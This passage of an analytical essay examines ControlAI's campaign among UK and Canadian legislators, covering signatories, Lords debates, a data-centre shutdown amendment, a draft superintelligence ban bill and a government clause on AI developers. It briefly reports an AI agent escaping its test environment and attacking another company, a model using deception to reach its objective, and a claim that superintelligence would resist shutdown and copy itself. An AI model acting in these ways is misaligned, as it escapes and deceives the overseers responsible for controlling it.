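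American cosponsorship is a better predictor of votes, since the cosponsor has backed an actual bill. In *Commitment and Consequences* (2013), William Bernhard and Tracy Sulkin found that few House members cosponsored a bill and then voted against it, and that those who did had more trouble getting colleagues to support their own bills afterwards. But party leaders largely decide which bills reach a vote, so cosponsors seldom have to choose between a bill and their leaders.

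Some lawmakers back out when they do have to choose. In 1993 and 1994, more than half of the House cosponsored the "A to Z" plan, which would have set aside time for votes on spending cuts. Democratic leaders opposed it. Supporters needed 218 signatures on a petition to force it to the floor. They had enough cosponsors, but some refused to sign and the petition failed. Krehbiel wrote about them in *Cosponsors and Wafflers from A to Z* (1995). Supporters of a ban on superintelligence face a similar difficulty because the government opposes it and controls most of the time in the Commons.

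### Who signed

ControlAI's public list had 120 different names in mid-May 2026. lgonza and the co-author had counted 125 supporters on 5 May, so about five people at Westminster were missing from the list. The table shows how many of the 120 belong to each group, alongside the group's size. MPs are listed under the party they stood for in 2024, and the devolved legislatures are shown as they were before the May 2026 elections.

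| Group | On the list | Members | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour MPs | 25 | 411 | 6% |
| Conservative MPs | 3 | 121 | 2% |
| Liberal Democrat MPs | 1 | 72 | 1% |
| Scottish National Party (SNP) MPs | 5 | 9 | 56% |
| Plaid Cymru MPs | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| Green MPs | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| Alliance and SDLP MPs (Northern Ireland) | 2 | 3 | 67% |
| All other MPs | 0 | 26 | 0% |
| Peers | 44 | about 800 | about 6% |
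| Scottish Parliament | 16 | 129 | 12% |
| Welsh Parliament | 9 | 60 | 15% |
| Northern Ireland Assembly | 7 | 90 | 8% |

The support is cross-party but very uneven. The SNP, Plaid Cymru, the Greens, Alliance and the SDLP won 20 seats between them in 2024 and supplied 15 of the 44 MPs, while Labour, the Conservatives and the Liberal Democrats won 604 and supplied 29. No small party will have to pay for a regulator or explain to an American president why Britain is restricting American companies, so its MPs risk little by signing. Where all of a party's MPs sign, they may also have decided together, in which case four signatures reflect something like one decision.

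The Conservative signatures are the clearest sign that lawmakers are less willing to sign when doing so could hurt their careers. Only three Conservative MPs are on the list, compared with about 17 Conservative peers, more peers than from any other party. The peers are probably freer to voice concern about AI, since they will never face another selection meeting or election and many have finished their ministerial careers, though they may instead be more worried about AI than the MPs are.

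Former ministers are prominent among the supporters. They include Viscount Camrose, who was AI minister under Rishi Sunak; Sir John Whittingdale, a former culture secretary; and Baroness Evans, a former leader of the House of Lords. Anneliese Dodds and Lord Hunt of Kings Heath were ministers in the Labour government when ControlAI started its briefings, and left office in 2025. While they were ministers, collective responsibility would have prevented them from signing, whatever their views.

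The same rule keeps a large part of the governing party off the list, including the people with the most power over AI policy. The law allows up to 95 ministers in the Commons, and several dozen more MPs serve as ministers' unpaid aides, who also have to support the government in votes. Perhaps 130 Labour MPs can't sign, so the 25 who did are about 9% of those who were free to.

Their absence also doesn't mean that they are unconcerned. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to rally behind the principle that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Some of ControlAI's supporters have never gone that far. Liam Byrne, a committee chair who was not on the May list, had just asked Burnham about the danger of companies using AI to improve AI "without humans in the loop" (Byrne, *Today’s AI debate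 with Andy Burnham*, 2026).

One serving minister, Naomi Long, did sign. She returned as Northern Ireland's justice minister in 2024, but she belongs to a devolved government and the statement's demand is addressed to the UK government. All 32 devolved members who signed were likewise asking another government to act.

### The statement, the amendment and the letter

By May 2026, 93 MPs and peers had signed the statement. In March, 11 MPs had cosponsored Alex Sobel's amendment to give ministers emergency powers to shut down data centres and AI systems. In September, more than 70 MPs and peers signed a letter asking Burnham to back Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence. These counts alone don't show that a quarter of the supporters dropped out when the campaign asked for a ban, or that most of the rest did when it asked for legal text.

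The names don't support this. Sobel and eight of the cosponsors on the parliamentary page for his *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026) were on ControlAI's list in May. The eight were Ben Lake, Chris Bloore, Dawn Butler, John Whitby, John McDonnell, Brian Leishman, Neil Duncan-Jordan and Sir Desmond Swayne. The other three cosponsors, George Freeman, Iqbal Mohamed and Samantha Niblett, were not on the list, although it omitted about five supporters and any of the three could be among them. Perhaps a quarter of the amendment's backers therefore came from outside the list.

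Only 44 of the 120 people on the list could sign the amendment, because peers and members of the devolved legislatures can't sign amendments in the Commons. Nine of those 44, or about 20%, led or cosponsored it. The share of MPs who agreed when asked is unknown, because nobody has published which MPs Sobel asked. Some of the 44 may also have joined the list after March.

The amendment also asks for different things from the statement. It defines a catastrophic risk as one likely to cause, for example, large-scale disruption to essential services or severe harm to human life, and it would make it an offence for data centre operators to ignore the resulting rules. An MP worried about hackers shutting down hospitals could support it without considering extinction. Freeman, a former Conservative science minister, is one of the better-known backers named in Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill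 switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. Near the end, however, the amendment would also require ministers to report regularly on the causes of AI emergencies, including the development of "superintelligent AI". Its cosponsors accepted that phrase in a proposed law, a greater commitment than the statement asked of its signatories.

Three of the seven Labour cosponsors had already shown they would defy their party. Labour suspended McDonnell in 2024, and Duncan-Jordan and Leishman in 2025, for rebelling over welfare, and later readmitted them. Such members have less to lose by annoying the whips, the MPs who enforce party discipline, than a loyalist who hopes for office, so their signatures are weaker evidence of what they think about AI.

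Besides Sobel's better-known allies in ControlAI itself, Stan names five signatories of the September letter: McDonnell, Lord Goldsmith, Baroness Foster, Lord Butler of Brockwell and Baroness Benjamin. All but Benjamin were on the May list. Journalists pick out famous people, so this overlap of four out of five is a poor guide to the other 65 or more signatories. The letter's signatories included 15 former ministers, and clearly many of them had gone from asking for regulation to asking for a ban. It is unknown how many of the 93 refused to do the same. Some may have declined, some may never have seen the letter, and some may have taken jobs that prevented them from signing after Burnham formed a government.

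### What supporters say in their own speeches

The House of Lords debated the control of advanced AI on 8 January 2026. Twelve members spoke besides the minister, and nine of the twelve were on ControlAI's list in May. Their speeches, reproduced on the website Parallel Parliament (2026), show how much lawmakers who endorsed the same four sentences can disagree.

Lord Fairfax, who opened the debate, clearly believes in the risk. He called superintelligence the most pressing issue facing humanity, said there might be only five years left to deal with it, and urged the government to recognise it publicly as an extinction threat and to stop anyone building it in Britain. He traced his interest to a book, and first told the House about his concerns when he was a peer in his twenties. He spoke on the subject again two years before this debate, when ControlAI had not yet begun its briefings, so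 the campaign can hardly have converted him.

Baroness Cass agreed with nearly all of this and feared that five years was optimistic. She relied mostly on other people's judgment, saying, "If the AI executives are worried, I am worried". That is a sensible way for someone outside the field to form a view, but it means her support might fade if the executives changed their minds or she stopped trusting them.

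Baroness Kidron commended Fairfax for raising a fundamental question, then spoke mainly about Britain's dependence on American technology companies, including a £240 million defence contract for Palantir. "AI will not evade human control because it suddenly becomes clever," she said, but because people had designed systems in which no one is responsible. This comes close to rejecting the usual argument for extinction risk, in which the system's cleverness is the problem. Yet she can honestly sign the statement because it calls for binding regulation, which she wants.

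Her work on legislation is similar. She and Lord Clement-Jones, another supporter, proposed an amendment to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* to find out whether the bill covered AI models such as chatbots. This is ordinary, useful regulation. In LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), another supporter described the campaign by quoting the statement's final sentence, which is about binding regulation. The supporter wanted an AI bill aimed at the most powerful systems so that specialised ones could thrive.

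Baroness Harding, who had not signed, sounded more worried about runaway AI than Kidron, who had. Harding spoke of "very real fears" that the technology could get out of control, and proposed a commission like the one that settled Britain's rules on embryo research in the 1980s.

Speeches are imperfect evidence too, because the campaign helps with them. Fairfax thanked ControlAI for its support in preparing his, and Baroness Ritchie credited its advisers for her understanding that no technical solution was in sight. Baroness Foster told the House that modern AI is "grown", and Lord Goldsmith quoted the head of Anthropic's guess that researchers understand perhaps 3% of how it works. Both points appear in ControlAI's briefings. The members had at least listened and thought the material good enough to repeat, but a speech built from a campaign's material shows less about the speaker than one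 they worked out alone.

On 8 January, Foster talked about unsafe AI toys, called superintelligent AI the riskiest kind, and asked Labour to honour its manifesto. Three weeks later, in a debate that Lord Hunt opened and Westminster Brief transcribed, she thanked ControlAI and urged the minister to acknowledge extinction risk formally and to lead efforts to prohibit superintelligence. In September she signed the letter. The public record would look the same whether she became more convinced as she learned more or kept agreeing as the campaign asked her for more.

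Sobel's own view is clearer. In PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, he wrote that if anyone builds a superintelligent system with methods like today's, "nobody will control it once it exists". He said it would resist shutdown, copy itself, and endanger the country that built it as much as any other. The statement he signed only reported experts' warnings, but in the article he made the claim himself. By then he had led an amendment and was about to introduce a bill.

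### A ladder of evidence

The table lists acts roughly in order of how much effort or political risk they involve, from least to most. Each is better evidence that a lawmaker is convinced than a signature alone, though an unconvinced lawmaker might still have a reason to do it.

| Act | UK example | Why an unconvinced member might still do it |
|---|---|---|
| Signing the statement | 125 supporters by May 2026 | It takes a minute and repeats a manifesto promise |
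| Making a speech | Fairfax asks the government to recognise an extinction threat | The campaign helps with the text, and the member can stick to quoting experts |
| Asking a question | Goldsmith asks about talks with other governments on superintelligence | It takes a few lines and commits the member to no policy |
| Leading an amendment or bill | Sobel's emergency powers and proposed ban | It brings publicity and is unlikely to become law |
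| Voting against one's party | Labour's suspended rebels show the price, though they rebelled over welfare | The member often rebels, or objects to something else |

The middle rows are only loosely ordered. A written question takes less work than a speech, and a speech in which a member personally asserts that AI could cause extinction is better evidence of belief than a question that merely mentions superintelligence. Questions are more useful as a sign of persistence. Goldsmith submitted his on 11 September 2026, the date on the letter to Burnham, and had already spoken on the subject in January. The answer in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) described Britain's work with other countries on testing AI but did not use the word "superintelligence". If he keeps asking after answers like that, when no campaign letter coincides with his questions, it will be hard to attribute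 his interest to politeness.

An MP may introduce a bill without expecting or even wanting it to pass as written, and a campaign may have drafted it. Sobel's bill is convincing evidence of his beliefs because he also wrote an article in which he explains why he thinks the danger is real and admits that the bill alone may not produce an international agreement.

A vote against one's own party is the strongest evidence of a lawmaker's conviction, but lawmakers have the fewest chances to give it. Many peers, including Kidron and Cass, are crossbenchers, who belong to no party and so have no whip to defy. Opposition MPs can usually vote for AI regulation without upsetting their own leaders. That leaves Labour backbenchers, who can rebel only when a measure comes to a vote. As of early June 2026, the Commons had not considered Sobel's amendment, so none of its Labour backers had yet had to choose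 between it and the government.

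## What followed in the UK Parliament?

The Commons finished with the bill without voting on Sobel's amendment, so the Labour MPs who backed the amendment never had to choose between it and the government. Nothing else the campaign asked Parliament for in 2026 had become law by December. Supporters got debates in both Houses, ControlAI helped to write an amendment and then a bill, and more than 70 parliamentarians wrote to the prime minister. In October the government asked Parliament for its first powers over the companies that develop AI, but it wrote the clause itself and gave cyber security as the reason.

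| Date in 2026 | Event | What it could change in law |
|---|---|---|
| 8 January | Lords debate on keeping advanced AI controllable | Nothing, though a minister has to reply |
| 29 January | Lords debate on an international moratorium | Nothing, though a minister has to reply |
| March to June | Sobel's amendment to the cyber security bill | Ministers could have gained power to shut down data centres and AI systems |
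| 8 September | Sobel introduces a bill to ban superintelligence | New crimes and inspection powers, if both Houses passed it |
| 11 September | Letter to the prime minister | Nothing |
| 19 October | Government clause on AI in the cyber security bill | Ministers could make rules for AI developers |
| 13 November | Listed date for the second reading of Sobel's bill | Approval would have sent the bill on to a committee |
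| 19 November | Ben Lake's Commons debate | Nothing, though a minister has to reply |
| 30 November | Prime minister's statement on AI | Nothing until the government legislates |

### Two debates in the Lords

Lord Fairfax's debate on 8 January was a "question for short debate", in which members make brief speeches and a minister answers, without a vote. He had a topical reason for it, as Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, had warned a few weeks earlier about autonomous AI systems that might evade human control. Fairfax wanted ministers to recognise the extinction threat, introduce a ban in Britain and champion an international one.

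Lord Leong, replying for the government, agreed to none of this. According to the transcript on Parallel Parliament, he said that most AI "should be regulated at the point of use", by the bodies that already oversee each field. Lord Clement-Jones asked whether that let the developers of general-purpose systems escape regulation. Leong answered that ministers were still working out at which level to regulate, and that he personally doubted one bill could cover everything.

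Regulating AI where people use it makes sense if the main dangers come from bad uses, such as a biased hiring tool. But it does little about the danger that worries the campaigners, which could arise on a developer's own computers before the system has any users. Three weeks later, Clement-Jones similarly argued that nobody could regulate the use of a system already beyond their control.

Leong pointed instead to the AI Security Institute, a government body that had tested more than 30 of the most capable models, and to a fund of up to £15 million for research on keeping advanced AI controllable. The Conservative Lord Colgrain complained that the government had promised binding rules and then stalled, so companies didn't know what to prepare for.

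Lord Hunt's debate on 29 January was about an international moratorium on superintelligence. About half of the ten members who spoke before the minister supported one. Lord Tarassenko, who had consulted colleagues at the AI Security Institute, thought nobody could enforce a moratorium. He preferred a commission on the ethics of superintelligence and a consultation on whether companies should be legally required to open their models for safety testing. Another peer thought a moratorium highly desirable but impossible while Donald Trump was president. A Labour member hoped the government had no plan to suppress superintelligence, and doubted that Ofcom, the communications regulator, could cope with superintelligence on top of its existing work.

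One of the last speakers in the Westminster Brief transcript raised the problem of cheating. North Korea got nuclear weapons even though they require enriched uranium and huge facilities. The speaker thought superintelligence would need fewer resources and be easier to hide, so a one-sided moratorium would only help North Korea or al-Qaeda build it first. Lord Goldsmith, however, had said on 8 January that the most advanced systems depend on massive data centres and on chips that only a few machines can make, which gives governments places to monitor and control. If he is right, al-Qaeda is unlikely to build superintelligence, but a hostile state could still build a data centre and refuse to let inspectors in. That is a serious objection to a ban by Britain alone, but a weaker one to Hunt's proposal for an international agreement.

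Clement-Jones told the House that more than 100 parliamentarians backed ControlAI's campaign and that its proposals included a ban on superintelligence. Both statements were true, but together they made support for a ban sound much wider than the signatures showed.

The government offered no more in the second debate than it had in the first. The minister said that it was prepared to take further action but that she was "unable to speculate on any further legislation". She also repeated, almost word for word, Leong's remark that nobody could be sure how AI would affect society over the next five, 10 or 20 years.

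### The power to switch off a data centre

Unlike a debate, an amendment becomes law along with the bill if Parliament accepts it. Sobel's amendment, new clause 12 (NC12), was to a government bill on how essential services protect their computer networks. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* gives the full text.

NC12 would have let ministers write regulations giving themselves the power to order a shutdown in an emergency. A minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system running in a data centre had caused or contributed to the compromise of an important network, and that the result was a catastrophic risk. The minister would then have had seven days to explain the decision to Parliament. If ministers had enforced a shutdown themselves, the operator could have gone to the High Court, which could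 have cancelled the order or awarded compensation. Data centres would have had to install the necessary equipment and hold regular drills so that staff knew how to carry out a shutdown.

The power in NC12 covered only AI systems available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to essential services, so it would have excluded a model that a company was still testing. The agent that escaped OpenAI's test environment in July was still being tested, so NC12 probably wouldn't have helped even if the escape had happened in a British data centre.

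ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes the group's work with Sobel on the proposal and suggests that it could define superintelligence in law for the first time. This is a generous reading, since the description of superintelligence appears only in the reporting duty at the end, and the shutdown power doesn't depend on it.

The Commons debated NC12 on 16 June, along with more than a dozen other proposals on subjects from electoral registers to the food supply. Sobel waited two hours to speak. According to the UK Parliament transcript, much of the discussion was about dependence on foreign technology. Dame Chi Onwurah, who chaired the science committee, mentioned the US government's recent decision to withdraw foreigners' access to Fable 5, an Anthropic model. MPs who worried about such dependence had a reason to want more control over AI even if they had never thought about extinction.

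According to the UK Parliament record, the Commons voted on three proposals that day and rejected them all. The closest lost by 84 votes and the others by 107 and 178. NC12 was not among them, and it lapsed when the Commons passed the bill. Backbenchers often withdraw amendments they expect to lose, and NC12, with 12 signatories, would almost certainly have lost. But a vote would have shown which Labour members were willing to defy the government over AI.

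### The bill to ban superintelligence

Sobel's next attempt went much further. On 8 September he used the ten minute rule to introduce a bill that would make it a crime to develop, deploy or operate superintelligence. Pinsent Masons quote him telling MPs that such a system would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres".

MPs debate only the general idea of a bill at this stage, but ControlAI had already written a full text. Its draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines superintelligence almost identically to the bill Sobel introduced, as quoted by Pinsent Masons, so the draft is a good guide to what the bill's supporters want.

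The draft defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage the country's security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. This definition depends on the damage a system could do, regardless of its intelligence. A specialised hacking program that could disable police networks might qualify, even if it could do nothing else and a person controlled it throughout. So would a system that outdid humans at everything but always obeyed them, provided it was capable of the damage. Defining the term this way makes some sense for a law about security, since a court would find it easier to judge what a system can do to the police than how intelligent it is. But nobody can safely test whether a system could overpower the army, so the definition is hard to apply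 before a system has done the damage.

Most of the draft therefore deals with precursors, as the Direct Institutional Plan had proposed.

| Precursor | What the draft includes | What the law would require |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Computing capacity designed for AI | Suppliers chosen by ministers record who their customers are, how much they use and, if known, what for |
| Skills | Hacking, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as weapons | Developers take precautions to stop their systems getting materially better at these |
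| Accelerants | Automated AI research | Nobody may do it |

Under the draft, an AI system counts as having one of these skills only if it can use the skill without meaningful human direction. Similarly, the draft would ban automated research only where the system influences the goals or methods and no person has approved them before each important stage. A company could still use AI to write code, as long as its staff made the decisions.

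Suppose a London firm trains a model to break into its clients' networks, with their permission, so that they can fix the weaknesses. If the model can do this without supervision, it has the capability that the draft calls hacking, because it could also break in without permission. Deliberately improving that skill would count as facilitating superintelligence, and the draft rules out the defence that the work was meant to be beneficial. ControlAI could reply that a system able to hack by itself could escape, whatever its makers intended. But the restriction would also hinder companies, which need such tools to find flaws before criminals do. The firm could avoid prosecution by having people direct each important step, but that would slow the work.

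The maximum penalty for an individual would be life imprisonment. A company could be fined up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, the same limit as in the Online Safety Act, Britain's law on harmful internet content. Courts would also have to confiscate the model, and normally destroy it. A person could commit the offence through recklessness, without intending to build superintelligence. A substantial improvement in one of the listed skills would create a presumption that the risk existed.

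The home secretary, rather than the technology secretary, would enforce all this, which fits ControlAI's view that superintelligence is mainly a matter of national security. Inspectors could enter a company's premises and test its models without showing the company the results. The home secretary could also order a company to stop an activity for up to six months, and could renew the order, once a dangerous skill was approaching a level that threatened security. Unlike NC12, this power would cover models still in testing and could be used before anything had gone wrong.

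The draft has ordinary mistakes. For example, the penalty for ignoring the required precautions refers to the wrong subsection, one that imposes a duty on the home secretary. Parliamentary lawyers could correct that quickly. A larger problem is that the ban explicitly exempts work carried out wholly outside the UK. It could affect Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, but an American company could continue the banned work in California.

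To deal with this, ControlAI's bill would require the home secretary to seek a worldwide ban, with inspections and measures to persuade other countries to join. The British government would have to host or co-host a meeting of ministers at least twice a year. It would also have to prepare plans for what to do if somebody built superintelligence anyway, and rehearse them every six months. Parliament can't force China to attend the meetings, so this part of the bill would guarantee little more than effort by the British government.

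The draft bill also would not create a new regulator, although that was one of the measures García Martínez had in mind when asking parliamentarians to support "binding regulation". Nor would it require a licence to train large models. The home secretary could give some of the enforcement work to an existing public body. A legislator who signed the UK statement hoping for an AI regulator might reasonably be disappointed with the bill.

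The second reading of Sobel's bill, the first debate on whether Parliament agrees with it in principle, was listed for Friday 13 November. Ten minute rule bills come after those of MPs who won a place in a ballot, so the Commons often runs out of time before it reaches them. If it reaches one after debating time has ended, a single MP can block it for the day by calling out "Object". A bill that the government opposes hardly ever gets past this stage, and Sobel's had not become law by December.

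### What the government said in September

Stan reports that the letter of 11 September asked Andy Burnham to back Sobel's bill. It also urged him to use Britain's presidency of the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, to pursue an international agreement in 2027, starting with a "coalition of the willing". The government refused to support the bill.

The House of Lords was by then considering the cyber security bill, and Clement-Jones had revived the idea of a shutdown power there. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* quotes him calling it a "vital safety net". The government rejected this too. It argued that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if the model remained available elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which reposts a BBC report.

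This is a good argument against relying on a British shutdown power to prevent extinction, since a system that threatened everyone would also threaten Britain from abroad. But the power could still be useful in other emergencies. If an AI system in a data centre outside London were disrupting hospitals, switching it off would help the hospitals whatever was happening in other countries.

The government's position was also less settled than the refusal suggested. A week earlier, Howse (2026) had reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious risks to national security. The objection to Clement-Jones's proposal also applies to these powers, unless they also cover the foreign companies that make the systems.

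### The clause the government wrote itself

The clause that the government tabled on 19 October does cover AI developers. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes it as giving ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and require them to run their own tests. Ministers could penalise companies that refused. The clause could apply because an energy company or a data centre might rely on an AI model, which could make the model's developer one of its critical suppliers.

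Smith complains that the government added the clause at the last stage when Parliament could make substantial changes, leaving about one day, the following Monday, to examine it properly. Smith also objects that Britain, which has no general-purpose AI developer of its own, needs quick access to foreign models, including for defence. That week OpenAI's tools had found a flaw in PHP, a programming language that experts estimate 70% of websites use.

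The first complaint seems fair, given how much the clause leaves ministers to decide later. On the second, Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU. Smith blames regulation, but Britain had no law aimed at AI developers when those delays happened, so the 7% must come from other laws, such as those on data protection, or from commercial decisions. The EU, which does have such a law, is only four percentage points higher. The figures suggest that regulation holds back some releases, though apparently not very many.

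According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the government's stated aim is to understand how AI cyber security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Ministers would consult the industry and write the detailed rules later. The clause therefore lets ministers impose duties, but companies have nothing new to comply with until ministers use that power.

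### November

Ben Lake's debate on regulating advanced AI, first announced for October, moved to 19 November. Like the Lords debates, it could not change the law, but it brought the subject to the elected chamber, where members answer to constituents and the government has to defend its policy.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also published a report that month calling for a regulator with powers set by an Act of Parliament. This proposal is closer than Sobel's bill to what the UK statement's signatories asked for. The government can reject a select committee's recommendations, but they are harder to dismiss than a campaign's because committee members have heard evidence from several sides.

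On 30 November Burnham called for humans always to keep control of AI, and set out four guardrails and a plan for Britain's G20 presidency. The September letter had asked him to use that presidency, so its signatories could claim to have been heard. But Britain was due to hold the presidency anyway, and a prime minister who wanted international action on AI would hardly have needed a letter to think of using it. The principle that humans must keep control also falls well short of a ban. OpenAI or Anthropic could agree to it and keep working towards superintelligence, since both say they intend to keep it under control.

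### How much did the campaign cause?

The campaign clearly influenced what Parliament discussed. Fairfax and Hunt both thanked ControlAI for its help, and ControlAI worked on NC12 and wrote the draft bill. Somebody would probably have held a debate about dangerous AI in 2026 without the campaign, especially after the warning from MI5, and Fairfax had been raising the subject for decades. But there probably wouldn't have been a 42-clause bill to ban superintelligence if ControlAI hadn't written one.

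The government's behaviour is harder to explain. Ministers refused to promise anything in January and let NC12 lapse in June, but by early September they were considering new powers over AI, and in October they proposed some. The campaign can't easily account for the change between June and September, because it had been asking for action throughout and had had more than 100 supporters since the previous December.

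Among other events in those months, OpenAI disclosed in July that its agent had escaped and attacked another company. Pinsent Masons mentions further disclosures by AI companies and the AI Security Institute about models acting in sophisticated ways that nobody had asked for, including one that used deception to achieve its objective. Financial regulators in several countries then warned about the risk to banks' computer systems. These are dangers to networks, which the October clause also addresses. Burnham had also become prime minister since the January debates, and new leaders often review their predecessors' policies.

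Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September got a lot of attention, but it can hardly have led to powers that ministers were already exploring by the 4th. It may have made the refusal of Sobel's bill more awkward for them, and it gave MPs another reason to want a debate in November.

If the campaign had been the main cause of the October clause, the clause would presumably be closer to what the campaign asked for. It contains no ban, and published accounts of it mention neither superintelligence nor a general power to shut down data centres. The closest earlier proposals came from outside the campaign. In January, Tarassenko suggested compelling companies to open their models for testing, in the same speech in which he called a moratorium unenforceable. In June, a separate Commons amendment proposed sending technical information about AI-related cyber incidents to the AI Security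 Institute within 72 hours. The October clause resembles a combination of these two proposals more than it resembles NC12.

The campaign could still have helped indirectly. Tarassenko made his suggestion in a debate that ControlAI had supported, and an official looking for ideas in August would have found months of speeches on the subject. Campaigners might also argue that ministers offered a modest clause to avoid a stronger one, as governments sometimes do when a backbench amendment is attracting support. The October timing would fit this, since the Lords had been considering Clement-Jones's proposal. But Labour had easily defeated every amendment to the bill in the Commons in June, and the Commons can reverse changes that the Lords make, so the threat of a stronger clause was small.

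Most likely, ministers acted because of the summer's incidents, and the campaign had little effect on what they chose to do. Government papers could prove this wrong if they showed that officials had started work on the clause before July or had used ControlAI's briefings to write it. The campaign would then deserve much more of the credit.

### Who gets to see ministers

ControlAI's supporters offer another explanation for the government's caution, that ministers hear mostly from the industry. lgonza and a co-author counted at least 530 meetings with industry over roughly a year and about one with ControlAI, though such a count leaves some things out.

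The gap is partly because the industry includes hundreds of companies and ControlAI is one small group, but Google alone still had far more meetings than ControlAI. The published records describe the purpose of each meeting in a few words and don't include what anybody said. A company that came to discuss building a data centre in Wales may not have mentioned regulation. The records also omit most contact with civil servants, who do much of the work on policy.

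Ministers had their own reasons to meet these companies. Leong told the Lords in January that the government had agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian company Cohere to secure access to their models, and that it had a fund of around £500 million for British AI businesses. The AI Security Institute can test a model only if its developer cooperates. A government that works this way will meet the industry often, so the meetings may be as much a result of its policy as a cause of it.

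The count ends in late 2025, before the events of 2026. In October the government proposed to inspect AI developers, after previously declining to regulate them, so access can't have decided everything. The figures are good evidence that ministers heard the companies' point of view far more often than the campaign's, but they don't measure how much difference this made.

### Which duties are binding in December 2026

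No Act of Parliament bans superintelligence, requires a licence to train a powerful model or makes developers have their models tested for the risk of losing control. The AI Security Institute still relies on voluntary agreements, and the government has not kept its manifesto promise of binding regulation for the most powerful models. The October clause would allow ministers to require testing, but only once they have consulted the industry and written the rules.

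Most of the laws that apply to AI were written for other purposes. Data protection and equality law cover decisions about people's jobs, credit and access to services, whether or not a computer makes them. The Online Safety Act covers some chatbots, and Ofcom can fine companies that break it. According to Westminster Brief, the existing cyber security rules apply to operators of essential services in energy, health, transport, drinking water and digital infrastructure, and to some digital service providers. An electricity company has to manage the risks to its own network, including any from AI, but those rules place no matching duty on the AI's developer.

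People can also sue. A taskforce on English private law concluded that businesses and individuals could be liable for harm that AI causes even if they did not intend it, for example where a professional failed to take reasonable care. This gives companies a reason to guard against ordinary accidents, but it deters them much less from risking extinction, because nobody would be left to sue.

A company that openly set out to build superintelligence in London today would not commit an offence by trying, although the minister Kanishka Narayan has claimed that superintelligence is already effectively banned. He has a point if he means that a company would break existing laws by deliberately using such a system to seize control of a power station. But Britain's main law against hacking punishes people who intend to get into a computer without permission, and a developer whose system did so unprompted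 might not have had that intention.

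## Does the method work in Canada, Germany and the European Parliament?

ControlAI took its British method to Canada with a single employee, Samuel Buteau, who had spent more than ten years in AI research, partly at Mila, the Montreal institute where he worked on safety with Yoshua Bengio. According to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, one staff member had met 100 Canadian lawmakers in about nine months by early May 2026, so the briefings must have started around August 2025. ControlAI has since put the total at more than 120.

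Buteau has met over a quarter of the Canadian Parliament's 448 members (343 elected MPs and 105 appointed senators). In Britain, about three advisers had met about 9% of legislators by early May 2026, sixteen months after the cold emails began. Buteau has averaged roughly 13 lawmakers a month, including 34 in February 2026, while each British adviser has averaged about three.

Buteau had some advantages. García Martínez had already tried the pitch on dozens of British parliamentarians, and from December Buteau could cite more than 100 British supporters. As a scientist who had worked with Bengio, he was harder to dismiss than a policy adviser from London. AI was also in the news. In February, after a mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, it emerged that OpenAI had earlier banned the attacker's ChatGPT account.

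### Sixteen names and a party

In June 2026, ControlAI launched its Canadian statement calling for an international ban on superintelligence, with the support of more than 30 MPs and senators. However, AI Governance Tracker's *Cross-party MPs and senators back ControlAI campaign to prohibit superintelligent AI* names only 16 people. One of them, Martin Champoux, signed on behalf of all the MPs of the Bloc Québécois, a party that favours Quebec's independence and runs candidates only there.

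The Bloc won 22 seats in 2025. One of those MPs, Simon-Pierre Savard-Tremblay, now sits as an independent and signed for himself, which leaves 21. An early copy of ControlAI's page listed 12 names besides Champoux's. Adding the Bloc's 21 makes 33, which is presumably how the campaign got past 30.

Champoux's signature shows that the party has taken a position, but not how many of his 20 colleagues had a briefing, read the statement or would have signed it alone. If an endorsement means a named legislator's own support, Canada had 16 at the launch. A party's support is valuable in a different way, because 21 MPs who have agreed on a position will probably vote together, while 21 backbenchers who signed individually might not. But the party could drop the position in a single meeting.

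| Group | Signed by name | Seats |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal MPs | 3 | 169 |
| Conservative MPs | 4 | 144 |
| MPs elected for the Bloc Québécois | 2, one on behalf of the party | 22 |
| New Democratic and Green MPs | 0 | 8 |
| Senators | 7 | 105 |

The seats are those each party won in 2025. All three Liberals (Judy Sgro, Jonathan Wilkinson and Steven Guilbeault) are former cabinet ministers, as are many of the British supporters. The absence of Greens and New Democrats is more surprising, since every Green MP at Westminster signed. But there are so few names that this may only reflect whom Buteau happened to meet.

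About two thirds of the supporters represent Quebec if the whole Bloc Québécois caucus is counted among them. Buteau worked in Montreal and Bengio teaches there, so local contacts may have mattered as much as the argument.

ControlAI hasn't published a Canadian conversion rate. If all the supporters came from the 120 briefings, the rate would be about one in eight, or three in ten counting the other Bloc MPs. The British rate was one in three at a similar stage, but the British statement asked only for regulation, which was easier to agree to than the Canadian request. Some of the 120 may also have met Buteau before there was a statement to sign.

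### What the committees heard

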